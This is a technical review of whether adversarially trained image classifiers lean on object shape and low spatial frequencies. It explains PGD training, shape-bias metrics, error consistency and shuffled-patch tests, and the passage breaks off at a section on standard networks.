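# Shape bias and low-frequency reliance in adversarially trained vision models

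## What are adversarial training, shape bias and spatial frequency?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the same answer when a picture is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. During training, an attack procedure alters each picture, within a fixed limit, to raise the classifier's error as much as it can, and the classifier learns from the altered picture instead of the original. Researchers developed the method as a defence, but it has a side effect. Classifiers trained this way go by an object's shape rather than its texture more often than ordinary ones do, and they rely more on the broad layout of a picture than on its fine detail. People also go mostly by shape, so the change looks like a move toward human vision. It is less clear how far the similarity extends, since the same classifiers fail on many degraded or redrawn pictures that a person can name at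 a glance.

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass a picture through many layers of small learned filters and output a probability for each class. The usual training set is ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual network is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. In this report, a robust model is one that was trained adversarially. A standard model has the same architecture but was trained only on unperturbed pictures.

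### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is a picture that a person can hardly tell from an ordinary one and that a network nevertheless misclassifies. On photographs, very small changes are enough to fool a standard model, and the damage can be near total. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and a simple one-step attack brought it down to 6.4%. (That attack could move each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far from invisible.)

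Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of picture x. Adversarial training puts the worst case in place of the ordinary case:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here D is the distribution of pictures and labels, δ is a perturbation added to the picture, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the worst loss for a picture is small enough, no perturbation in S can fool the network on it. This formulation is appealing because the guarantee would cover even attacks within the limit that nobody has invented yet.

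The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the perturbation, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each value ranges from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 can change every value by about 0.008 (two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file), or change nine values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can change every value by up to four brightness steps, but cannot change any value from 0 to 1.

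Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is standard even though the procedure climbs the loss. With an ℓ∞ budget it runs like this for each picture:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
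3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back into the budget: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, clip it to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the network's weights once on the perturbed picture.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round of the attack is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

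For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

The loss has many separate peaks inside the budget, so PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, which suggests but cannot prove that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Danskin's theorem partly justifies the weight update in step 5, because it implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss fell steadily in practice.

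Adversarial training has drawbacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the same team trained a wide network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255 and seven attack steps per update. Accuracy on clean pictures was 95.2% for the standard model and 87.3% for the robust one, which fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack. These results date from 2017 and don't reflect the best current methods, but some loss of clean accuracy is still usual. This complicates later comparisons, because a robust model's poor accuracy on foggy pictures may partly reflect lower accuracy on pictures in general. Training is also slower, since seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to each update. Very small networks may fail to learn at all, and some in the study ended up giving the same class for every input.

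### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested many researchers' long-standing assumption that CNNs recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into shapes. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which have shape but little or no texture. This could mean that the networks made little use of shape, or that the pictures looked too different from their training photographs. So the team also made cue-conflict images, which look more like natural pictures and combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

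They started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes such as cat, car, chair and bottle, and 48 texture pictures, three per class. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured objects showed many copies of the same object, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so that an error on a combined picture could not come from failing to recognize one of the originals. They then combined objects with textures using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the local patterns of another, to make images such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of classes, or 1,280 in total. The analysis used 1,200 of these, excluding the 80 that paired a class with itself and so had no conflict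 between shape and texture.

Ten people saw each picture briefly and clicked on one of the 16 classes. (The paper's main text gives the viewing time as 300 ms, but the timings in its appendix add up only if it was 200 ms.) They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and, for three older networks, 17.2% (VGG-16), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). A separate group of people, told to report the texture and ignore the shape, still leaned substantially toward shape.

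Networks seem to prefer texture mostly because it helps them classify ordinary training pictures, not because of their architecture. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer replaces each picture's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting. Its share of shape answers was 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. When they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, the networks learned to sort them by shape at least as easily as by texture.

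Two measures come out of a cue-conflict experiment, and it is easy to confuse them:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}} \qquad\qquad \text{shape accuracy} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

Shape bias and shape accuracy are measured on pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. Shape bias is the number of pictures a model classifies by shape, divided by the number it classifies by either shape or texture, so answers that match neither are left out. Shape accuracy divides the number classified by shape by the total number of pictures, so answers that match neither count as failures.

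Suppose model A gives the shape class on 240 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture class on 60 and something else on the other 900. Its shape bias is 240/300, or 80%, and its shape accuracy is 240/1,200, or 20%. Model B gives the shape class on 600, the texture class on 400 and something else on 200, so its shape bias is 60% and its shape accuracy is 50%. Ranking the models by shape bias would put A first, even though B recognises two and a half times as many shapes. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, warn that a model can get a high shape bias by sorting a few pictures by shape and giving nonsense answers on the rest.

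The discrepancy also occurs in real networks, in a milder form. Hermann and colleagues report both measures, calling shape accuracy "shape match". One of their ResNet-50 networks had a slightly higher shape bias than an Inception-ResNet v2 trained with the same cropping (28.4% against 27.9%) but a lower shape accuracy (16.3% against 19.8%). Their baseline ResNet-50 gave the shape class on 11.7% of pictures and the texture class on 48.4%, for a shape bias of 19.5%. That figure leaves out the other 40% or so of its answers, which matched neither class. Shape bias also rises whether a model gets better at recognizing shapes or only gets worse at recognizing textures, which matters when assessing robust models.

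### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency describes how rapidly brightness varies across an image, whereas shape and texture describe the objects in it. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, and high frequencies carry the fine detail.

The tool for separating them is the two-dimensional Fourier transform. It rests on a mathematical fact, that any digital picture, however irregular, equals a sum of gratings. A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, like a sine wave. Each has a direction, a frequency (how many stripes fit across the picture), an amplitude (how strong the contrast between stripes is) and a phase (where the stripes sit). For a picture f of n × n pixels the transform is

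$$F(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{n-1}\sum_{y=0}^{n-1} f(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i (ux+vy)/n}$$

where u and v count the cycles across the width and down the height. F(u, v) is a complex number whose size gives the amplitude of that grating and whose angle gives the phase. F(0, 0) is simply the total brightness. The frequency of a grating is √(u² + v²), in cycles per image. In a picture 224 pixels wide the finest vertical stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, which makes 112 cycles. An inverse transform adds all the gratings up again and restores the picture exactly.

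A row of four pixels with brightness values 10, 4, 2, 4 can be split into spatial frequencies. Subtracting the mean, 5, leaves 5, −1, −3, −1, which is the sum of a slow wave (4, 0, −4, 0) and a fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1). A wave's energy is the sum of its squared values, which is 32 for the slow wave and 4 for the fast one, so eight ninths of the variation in this row is at the lower frequency. A low-pass filter removes the fast wave and returns 9, 5, 1, 5, a smoother version of the row. A high-pass filter removes the slow wave and keeps the fast one.

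Filtering a photograph likewise means transforming it, setting the coefficients above the cutoff to zero (or those below it, for a high-pass filter), and transforming it back. Low-pass filtering makes the photograph look out of focus, while high-pass filtering leaves what look like thin outlines and grain on a grey background. Gaussian blur is a gentler low-pass filter that weakens the gratings more as their frequency rises. Shrinking a picture also acts as a low-pass filter, as Wolff and colleagues point out. A picture 64 pixels wide can hold at most 32 cycles across.

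Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. This is because neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same surface, such as a wall or the sky, and so have similar brightness, while abrupt changes take up little of the picture. The amplitude of a photograph's gratings falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the frequency, so their energy, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude, falls roughly as 1/f². A grating at 50 cycles per image therefore has about a hundredth of the energy of one at 5 cycles. There are more gratings at high frequencies, but this only partly offsets the fall. Under the 1/f² rule, gratings below about 11 cycles are only 1% of all those up to 112 cycles but hold roughly half the energy, excluding mean brightness.

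Texture often corresponds to high spatial frequencies and shape to low ones, but not always. Fur, bark and fabric consist of small repeated elements, so a blur removes them while the rough form of the animal or tree survives. However, Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, which can be true at any scale. The patches on a giraffe, for example, are a texture with large elements. In the same paper, they define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the silhouette. Sharp contours need high frequencies, so a strong low-pass filter makes the thin lines of a line drawing fade, even though the drawing is almost pure shape.

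Hermann and colleagues use an even broader notion of texture. Some of their test images are Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of a different letter, so "shape" and "texture" differ only in scale. In another of their datasets, the type of corruption counts as the texture, and one type is fog, a broad haze with little fine detail.

The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet gives experimental evidence that a network can have a strong shape bias without relying on low frequencies. It had a far stronger shape bias than the standard ResNet-50 and coped better with almost every distortion Geirhos and colleagues tried, except low-pass filtering. On defocus blur, its corruption error was 88.8, worse than the standard model's 74.7. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the network relied on sharp edges and that the paintings used to stylize its training images had filled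 them with high-frequency detail. If that is right, a network can prefer shape and still need high frequencies, so finding either shape bias or low-frequency reliance in a robust model does not, on its own, establish the other.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

Much of the comparison between models and people relies on one dataset, the model-vs-human benchmark, which Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 90 people in a darkened laboratory and collected 85,120 responses to 17 sets of altered pictures.

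Twelve of the sets apply a distortion, most at several strengths: colour removal, false colours, reduced contrast, low-pass filtering, high-pass filtering, uniform noise, rotation, phase noise (which displaces the gratings that make up a picture), power equalisation (which evens out their amplitudes) and three "eidolon" manipulations, which warp and scramble local detail. The other five, which remove or replace texture, are sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized images and the cue-conflict images described above.

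Each picture appeared for 200 ms, followed immediately by a patch of noise. The noise limits how long the brain can keep processing the picture, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single forward pass. The observer then picked one of 16 classes, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. ImageNet networks have 1,000 classes, so the benchmark averages the probabilities of all the fine classes that belong to each of the 16. Four observers saw the same pictures in most of the distortion sets, and five to ten did in the rest. The team defends these small numbers as normal practice in perception research, where a few people do a great many trials under tight control. The scores leave out the easiest strength of each distortion and any strength at which people average below 20% accuracy.

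Wolff and colleagues give the human averages on the benchmark as 72% accuracy, a shape bias of 0.96 and an error consistency of 0.43. People would probably be more accurate if they saw each image for more than 200 ms, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Some networks had already passed the human accuracy figure in 2021, including Noisy Student, which reached 83% after training that drew on 300 million images. On *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark with harder distortions, the best models are about level with the best human observer on three kinds of distortion and far ahead on three others. The robust models in the 2021 benchmark, by contrast, are ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet alone, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, alongside a control with a budget of 0.

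### Error consistency

Equal accuracy does not show that two observers work in the same way, because they may fail on different pictures. Counting how often they agree does not settle the matter either. Two observers who each get 95% of pictures right must agree on at least 90% of them (both right or both wrong), even if they never miss the same picture. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If the two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

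$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency, a statistic also known as Cohen's kappa, compares it with the observed agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means both fail on exactly the same pictures, and a negative value means one tends to fail where the other succeeds.

If a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 70 right, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If both are right on 62 pictures and both wrong on 12, they agree on 74, and κ = (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. On the 2018 cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues found an average κ of 0.331 between pairs of people and only 0.068 between people and a standard ResNet-50.

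The statistic records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person calls a distorted cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, the two count as agreeing. Similar errors are also necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems share a strategy. Unequal accuracy limits κ as well. In the example above, κ is highest when the model misses all 20 pictures that the person missed and 10 more, which gives an agreement of 0.90 and a κ of about 0.74. A robust model that is much less accurate than people on some set of pictures therefore cannot reach a κ of 1 there, however humanlike its mistakes are.

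## Do adversarially trained models choose shape when shape and texture conflict?

On cue-conflict images, adversarially trained models give the shape answer far more often than standard models do, and the difference grows with the perturbation budget. They still give it much less often than people do, and part of the rise in shape bias comes from giving fewer texture answers rather than more shape answers.

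### Three convolutional networks at one budget

Researchers had already found that robust models prefer shape on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. ImageNet was a harder test because it includes about 150 four-legged species, whose fur or skin helps a network tell them apart. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues took the standard versions from a public library and trained the robust ones themselves, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and seven attack steps per update. All six networks classified the 1,200 cue-conflict images.

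Adversarial training raised average shape bias from 24.6% to 67.1%. Shape bias rose from 26.4% to 65.3% for AlexNet, from 25.1% to 65.6% for GoogLeNet and from 22.2% to 70.4% for ResNet-50.

Robust models are less accurate on ordinary photographs, but the AlexNet result suggests that low accuracy alone doesn't make a model look shape-biased on this test. Standard AlexNet and the robust ResNet-50 have similar accuracy on ImageNet's validation set (56.5% and 57.9%), but their shape biases are 26.4% and 70.4%.

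Each network had only one trained copy, so small differences among the six don't mean much. Results for the same architecture can also vary considerably between studies. Standard AlexNet scored 42.9% in the original cue-conflict experiment, 16 points more than here. But the smallest rise Chen and colleagues found was 39 points, more than twice that difference.

### Larger budgets give a stronger shape bias

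In a 2021 benchmark study, Geirhos and colleagues found a "perfect relationship" between the shape bias of their ResNet-50 networks and the degree of adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks also had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the other models in the study, including some trained on hundreds of times as many images.

That study plotted its results without listing the values. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for 12 robust ResNet-50 networks. The table lists that paper's ℓ2 results alongside the ImageNet accuracies from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024). The two teams seem to have used the same publicly released networks.

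| ℓ2 budget | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 22.2% | 76.2% |
| 0.05 | 26.8% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 32.0% | 74.8% |
| 0.25 | 37.9% | 74.1% |
| 0.5 | 43.3% | 73.2% |
| 1 | 53.1% | 70.4% |
| 3 | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 56.1% |

At the smallest ℓ2 budget, 0.05, an attacker who spreads the change evenly moves each value in the picture by about a thirtieth of one brightness step. Shape bias is already a little higher at this budget, although a difference of under five points could be chance. At a budget of 0.5, shape bias has almost doubled, and accuracy on clean photographs has fallen by only three points. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 increases shape bias by another five points and lowers accuracy by nearly seven.

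A stronger shape bias does not always come with better resistance to attack. Gavrikov and Keuper attacked all the networks with a small ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255. Accuracy under attack peaked at 64.4% for the network trained with a budget of 1 and fell to 53.6% for the network trained with a budget of 5, which had the highest shape bias. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the budget-5 network classifies only 56.1% of unperturbed images correctly.

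Chen and colleagues' result at a budget of 3 is a useful replication because they trained their own ResNet-50. It scored 70.4%, within two points of the figure in the table. The studies that compare budgets are less independent of one another because they relied largely on one family of networks, which Salman and colleagues released in 2020. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that those networks share all their training settings except the attack. The trend with budget is therefore clear, but most of the evidence for it comes from models trained with one recipe.

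### Other norms and architectures

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) tested three ResNets of different depth and width, with nine ℓ2 budgets and five ℓ∞ budgets, since the ℓ∞ norm is more common in adversarial training. To include classifiers that are not convolutional, it also tested three sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer. Transformers cut a picture into patches and can combine information from distant patches at every layer, whereas a convolutional network starts with small neighbourhoods and covers larger areas layer by layer.

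They reported shape accuracy, not shape bias. The table gives their results at an ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Model | Standard | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.6% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 18.3% | 43.3% | 44.9% |
| XCiT-S12 | 25.6% | not tested | 46.8% |
| XCiT-M12 | not tested | not tested | 47.3% |
| XCiT-L12 | not tested | not tested | 48.8% |
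| People | 77.6% | | |

Adversarial training more than doubled the shape accuracy of every ResNet, and the robust ResNets finished within three points of each other despite their different sizes. XCiT-S12 started higher and gained less, 21 points compared with 23 to 27 for the ResNets. The largest XCiT has about four times as many parameters as the smallest, but its shape accuracy is only two points higher. The comparison didn't include standard versions of the two larger transformers because none were available, so it can't show how much adversarial training changed them.

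The choice of norm makes little difference. In the ResNets, shape accuracy increased with the budget under both norms. An ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 are not directly comparable, so Gavrikov and colleagues paired budgets that left a network with roughly the same accuracy on clean photographs. The shape biases that Kim and colleagues measured can be compared using the same pairs:

| Budgets paired by clean accuracy | Shape bias, ℓ2 | Shape bias, ℓ∞ |
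|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 0.1 and ℓ∞ 0.5/255 | 32.0% | 41.2% |
| ℓ2 1 and ℓ∞ 1/255 | 53.1% | 49.7% |
| ℓ2 3 and ℓ∞ 4/255 | 68.8% | 64.3% |
| ℓ2 5 and ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.8% | 73.6% |

The ℓ∞ network has a much higher shape bias than the ℓ2 network at the smallest budgets, the ℓ2 network has a slightly higher one in the next two pairs, and the two are equal in the last pair. Gavrikov and Keuper also saw no notable difference between the norms.

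### How a shape bias of 70% fits with a shape accuracy of 44%

Two robust ResNet-50 networks trained with the same norm and perturbation budget score 70.4% and 44.0%. These results are consistent because the first score is shape bias and the second is shape accuracy.

Shape bias is calculated only from images on which a network gives either the shape class or the texture class. The networks that Chen and colleagues tested did so on just 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images. The robust ResNet-50's 70.4% shape bias therefore means 471 to 617 shape answers, or 39% to 51% of all the images. The 44% that Gavrikov and colleagues measured is within that range.

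Combining the studies allows a rough estimate of how the standard model, the robust model and people classify every 100 images. For the standard ResNet-50, *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that 65.8% of images received a shape or texture answer, with a shape bias of 21.4%. For the robust model, the estimate uses the 44% shape accuracy and 70.4% shape bias. For people, it uses the benchmark's 77.6% and 96%.

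| Answers per 100 images | Shape | Texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 14 | 52 | 34 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 44 | 19 | 37 |
| People | 78 | 3 | 19 |

These numbers come from different copies of the networks, so they are only approximate. The shape accuracies also seem to include the 80 images that have no cue conflict, because the percentages fit counts out of 1,280 images, not 1,200 (43.98%, for example, is 563 out of 1,280). A network can get those 80 right by texture alone. If both ResNet-50 networks got all of them right, their shape accuracies on the real conflicts would be about 12% and 40%, which is still a large gain.

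On this estimate, adversarial training adds about 30 shape answers per 100 images and removes about 33 texture answers. Only the added shape answers show that the model recognises shape better. The robust ResNet-50 closes about two thirds of the gap in shape bias between the standard model and people, but less than half of the gap in shape accuracy.

People don't recognise every shape either. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images, and the participants got 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures right. Some of the images are hard to read, such as a keyboard obscured by elephant-skin texture, so a perfect score is not a sensible target for a model.

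### Does shape bias measure the ability to recognise shapes?

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations in Deep Neural Network*, object that shape bias ignores how competent a model is. For example, an untrained AlexNet with random weights had a shape bias of 46.6%, about twice that of a fully trained ResNet-50. Yet it gave the shape class on only 5.75% of images, roughly what guessing among 16 classes would produce.

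A model that guesses picks the shape class and the texture class about equally often, so its shape bias is near 50%. Making a texture-biased network's answers more random will therefore push its shape bias up from 22% toward 50%. Robust models are less accurate in general, so moderate shape biases, such as the 43.3% at a budget of 0.5, could in principle come from noisier answers alone. But noisier answers could not explain the 70% shape bias at a budget of 3 or a rise in shape accuracy from 17% to 44%.

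Doshi and colleagues propose an accuracy-corrected score:

$$\text{corrected shape bias} = \sqrt{\text{shape bias} \times \text{shape accuracy}}$$

The untrained AlexNet falls to 0.164 on this measure. Applying the formula to the figures above gives about 0.20 for the standard ResNet-50, 0.56 for the robust one and 0.86 for people. After the correction, the robust model still scores higher than the standard one, but far below people.

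Across more than 100 trained models, Doshi and colleagues found that higher shape bias came at least as much from fewer texture answers as from more shape answers. The ResNet-50 estimate above fits that pattern. None of their models exceeded 52.5% shape accuracy.

The correction can change which model looks more humanlike. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports each model's shape bias and the share of images on which it named either the shape class or the texture class. One of the models is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It has a shape bias of 66.4% and named one of the two classes on 86.7% of images, so its shape accuracy is about 58%. The robust ResNet-50 has a higher shape bias (70.4%) but much lower shape accuracy (44%).

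Nobody seems to have published a direct defence of the ratio against this objection. Wolff and colleagues cite the objection but still use shape bias, alongside accuracy and error consistency. This is reasonable, because shape bias does answer the narrower question of how often the cue is shape when a model recognises one of the two cues. The objection applies mainly to reading shape bias as a measure of how well a model recognises shape.

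Kim and colleagues argue that the whole test is unreliable, partly because it restricts answers to 16 classes. When they counted the network's top answer among all ImageNet labels instead, the shape bias of the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 rose from 69% to 86%, while the standard model's fell from 22% to 18%. Far fewer answers count under this second method. Averaged over standard convolutional networks, only 4% of images received a shape answer and 21% a texture answer.

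The replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A model scores 1 on a picture if it ranks the correct label first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. Its average score on the pictures for each cue is its sensitivity to that cue. The standard ResNet-50 had a shape sensitivity of 0.56 and a texture sensitivity of 0.57. The version adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 had sensitivities of 0.49 and 0.50. With a budget of 5, shape sensitivity was lower, at 0.43, while texture sensitivity was still 0.50. Across the 12 robust networks as a group, the balance between the two did not differ significantly from the standard model's (p = 0.489).

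The REFINED-BIAS result is the strongest evidence against the idea that adversarial training improves shape recognition in general, but it doesn't overturn the cue-conflict result. No image in REFINED-BIAS sets shape against texture, so the test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone. A network could recognise both slightly worse and still classify by shape when they conflict. Kim and colleagues also assumed that adversarial training should favour neither cue, then treated the null result as a sign that their test works, which is circular as evidence for that assumption.

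The cue-conflict images also favour texture, because style transfer applies it to the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* tested a standard ResNet-50 on the same images with everything outside the object masked. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, while the share of images with a shape or texture answer barely changed. Shrinking the masked objects to a quarter of their size raised it to 89.1%, although only 42.7% of images then received either answer. A standard model can thus look as shape-biased as a robust one if the images change. The comparison between standard and robust models is still fair because both were tested on the same images, but a figure like 70% applies only to that set of images.

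### Newer architectures

The robust networks in these studies are mostly old designs, such as AlexNet (2012) and ResNets (2015), and XCiT is the only transformer. Nobody appears to have published cue-conflict results for adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, or of the widely used transformers ViT and Swin.

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports shape biases for standard versions of these models: 34.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 32.1% for Swin-B, 45.5% for ViT-B/16 and 54.4% for ViT-L/16. All are above the standard ResNet-50's 22%, so adversarial training would have less room to raise them. The gain was smaller in XCiT-S12, so adversarial training might add less in transformers generally, but one pair of networks is not enough to tell.

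*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares an adversarially trained model with a ResNet-50 baseline and with networks trained on images that imitate the development of human eyesight, though it provides little information about architecture. The adversarially trained model had a lower shape bias than the developmentally trained networks and was well below the human range.

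## Do they use the global arrangement of an object or only local contours?

Adversarial training makes networks depend more on contours, but there is little evidence that it makes them better at using the overall arrangement of an object's parts. A network could give the shape answer on a cue-conflict image by recognising a few distinctive pieces of outline, such as a cat's ear or a car's wheel arch, wherever they appear. Vision scientists distinguish these local contour features from global, or configural, shape, which depends on how the parts fit together.

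### Shuffled pictures

One way to test whether a network uses global shape is to cut an image into a grid of square patches and shuffle them. Each patch keeps its texture but the object's layout is lost, so shuffling should reduce accuracy more for a network that relies on layout.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran this test with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained nine robust networks on each of two photograph datasets, Caltech-256 (about 30,600 pictures in 257 categories) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, with pictures only 64 pixels wide). Four of the nine had ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, three had ℓ2 budgets of 4, 8 and 12, and two were trained with a one-step attack instead of PGD. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

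To allow for the robust networks' lower clean accuracy, Zhang and Zhu also trained an underfitted network, which learned from clean pictures but ended up only about as accurate as some of the robust ones. They scored each network on the pictures it had classified correctly before shuffling. These are some of the results for Caltech-256:

| Network | Clean accuracy | 2 × 2 shuffle | 4 × 4 shuffle | 8 × 8 shuffle |
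|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 84.8% | 51.5% | 10.8% |
| Underfitted | 69.0% | 75.6% | 33.4% | 6.0% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 79.1% | 78.1% | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 72.2% | 68.5% | 26.5% | 8.2% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.4% | 58.1% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| Robust, ℓ2 8 | 69.8% | 63.4% | 22.2% | 8.5% |

The robust networks did worse than the standard one, and those trained with larger budgets did worse still. Every network did badly on the 8 × 8 grid, so the differences there mean little.

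The underfitted network also scored 18 points below the standard one on the 4 × 4 grid. The robust network closest to it in clean accuracy, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 8, scored 29 points below the standard one. Lower clean accuracy could therefore account for more than half of the robust network's gap, leaving about 11 points for adversarial training itself. Lower clean accuracy explains less on Tiny ImageNet, where the standard network scored 24.9% on the 4 × 4 grid, the underfitted one scored 23.6%, and a robust network with slightly better clean accuracy than the underfitted one scored 18.2%.

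Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. They used only photographs that both the standard and the robust version of an architecture classified correctly, which left 27,343 for ResNet-50. Across the same three grid sizes, ResNet-50 averaged 58.0% on the scrambled photographs with standard training and 34.5% with adversarial training. The averages were 49.7% and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, and 34.6% and 16.9% for AlexNet.

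They had no underfitted control, but standard AlexNet is a rough substitute because it is about as accurate as the robust ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs. The two did equally well on scrambled photographs (34.6% and 34.5%), despite their very different shape biases. The comparison isn't exact, because each architecture was tested on its own set of photographs and AlexNet's were probably easier. Still, it suggests that a poor score on scrambled photographs is weak evidence of a preference for shape.

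### What else shuffling damages

Both teams took these losses as evidence that robust networks rely on shape, and Zhang and Zhu concluded that these networks capture long-range structure better than standard ones. The losses suggest that robust networks depend more than standard ones on something that shuffling removes, which could be layout or something else.

Shuffling also cuts every contour that crosses a patch boundary, so a network that used only local contours would lose some of its evidence too. It creates false edges where unrelated patches meet. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 4 × 4 grid has six seams totaling 1,344 pixels, and an 8 × 8 grid has more than twice that length. These seams could mislead a network that is especially sensitive to contours, even if it did not use layout.

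### Local contours and global shape in standard networks

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested whether AlexNet and VGG-19 use global shape at all. Both are standard models without adversarial training, so the results serve only as a baseline.

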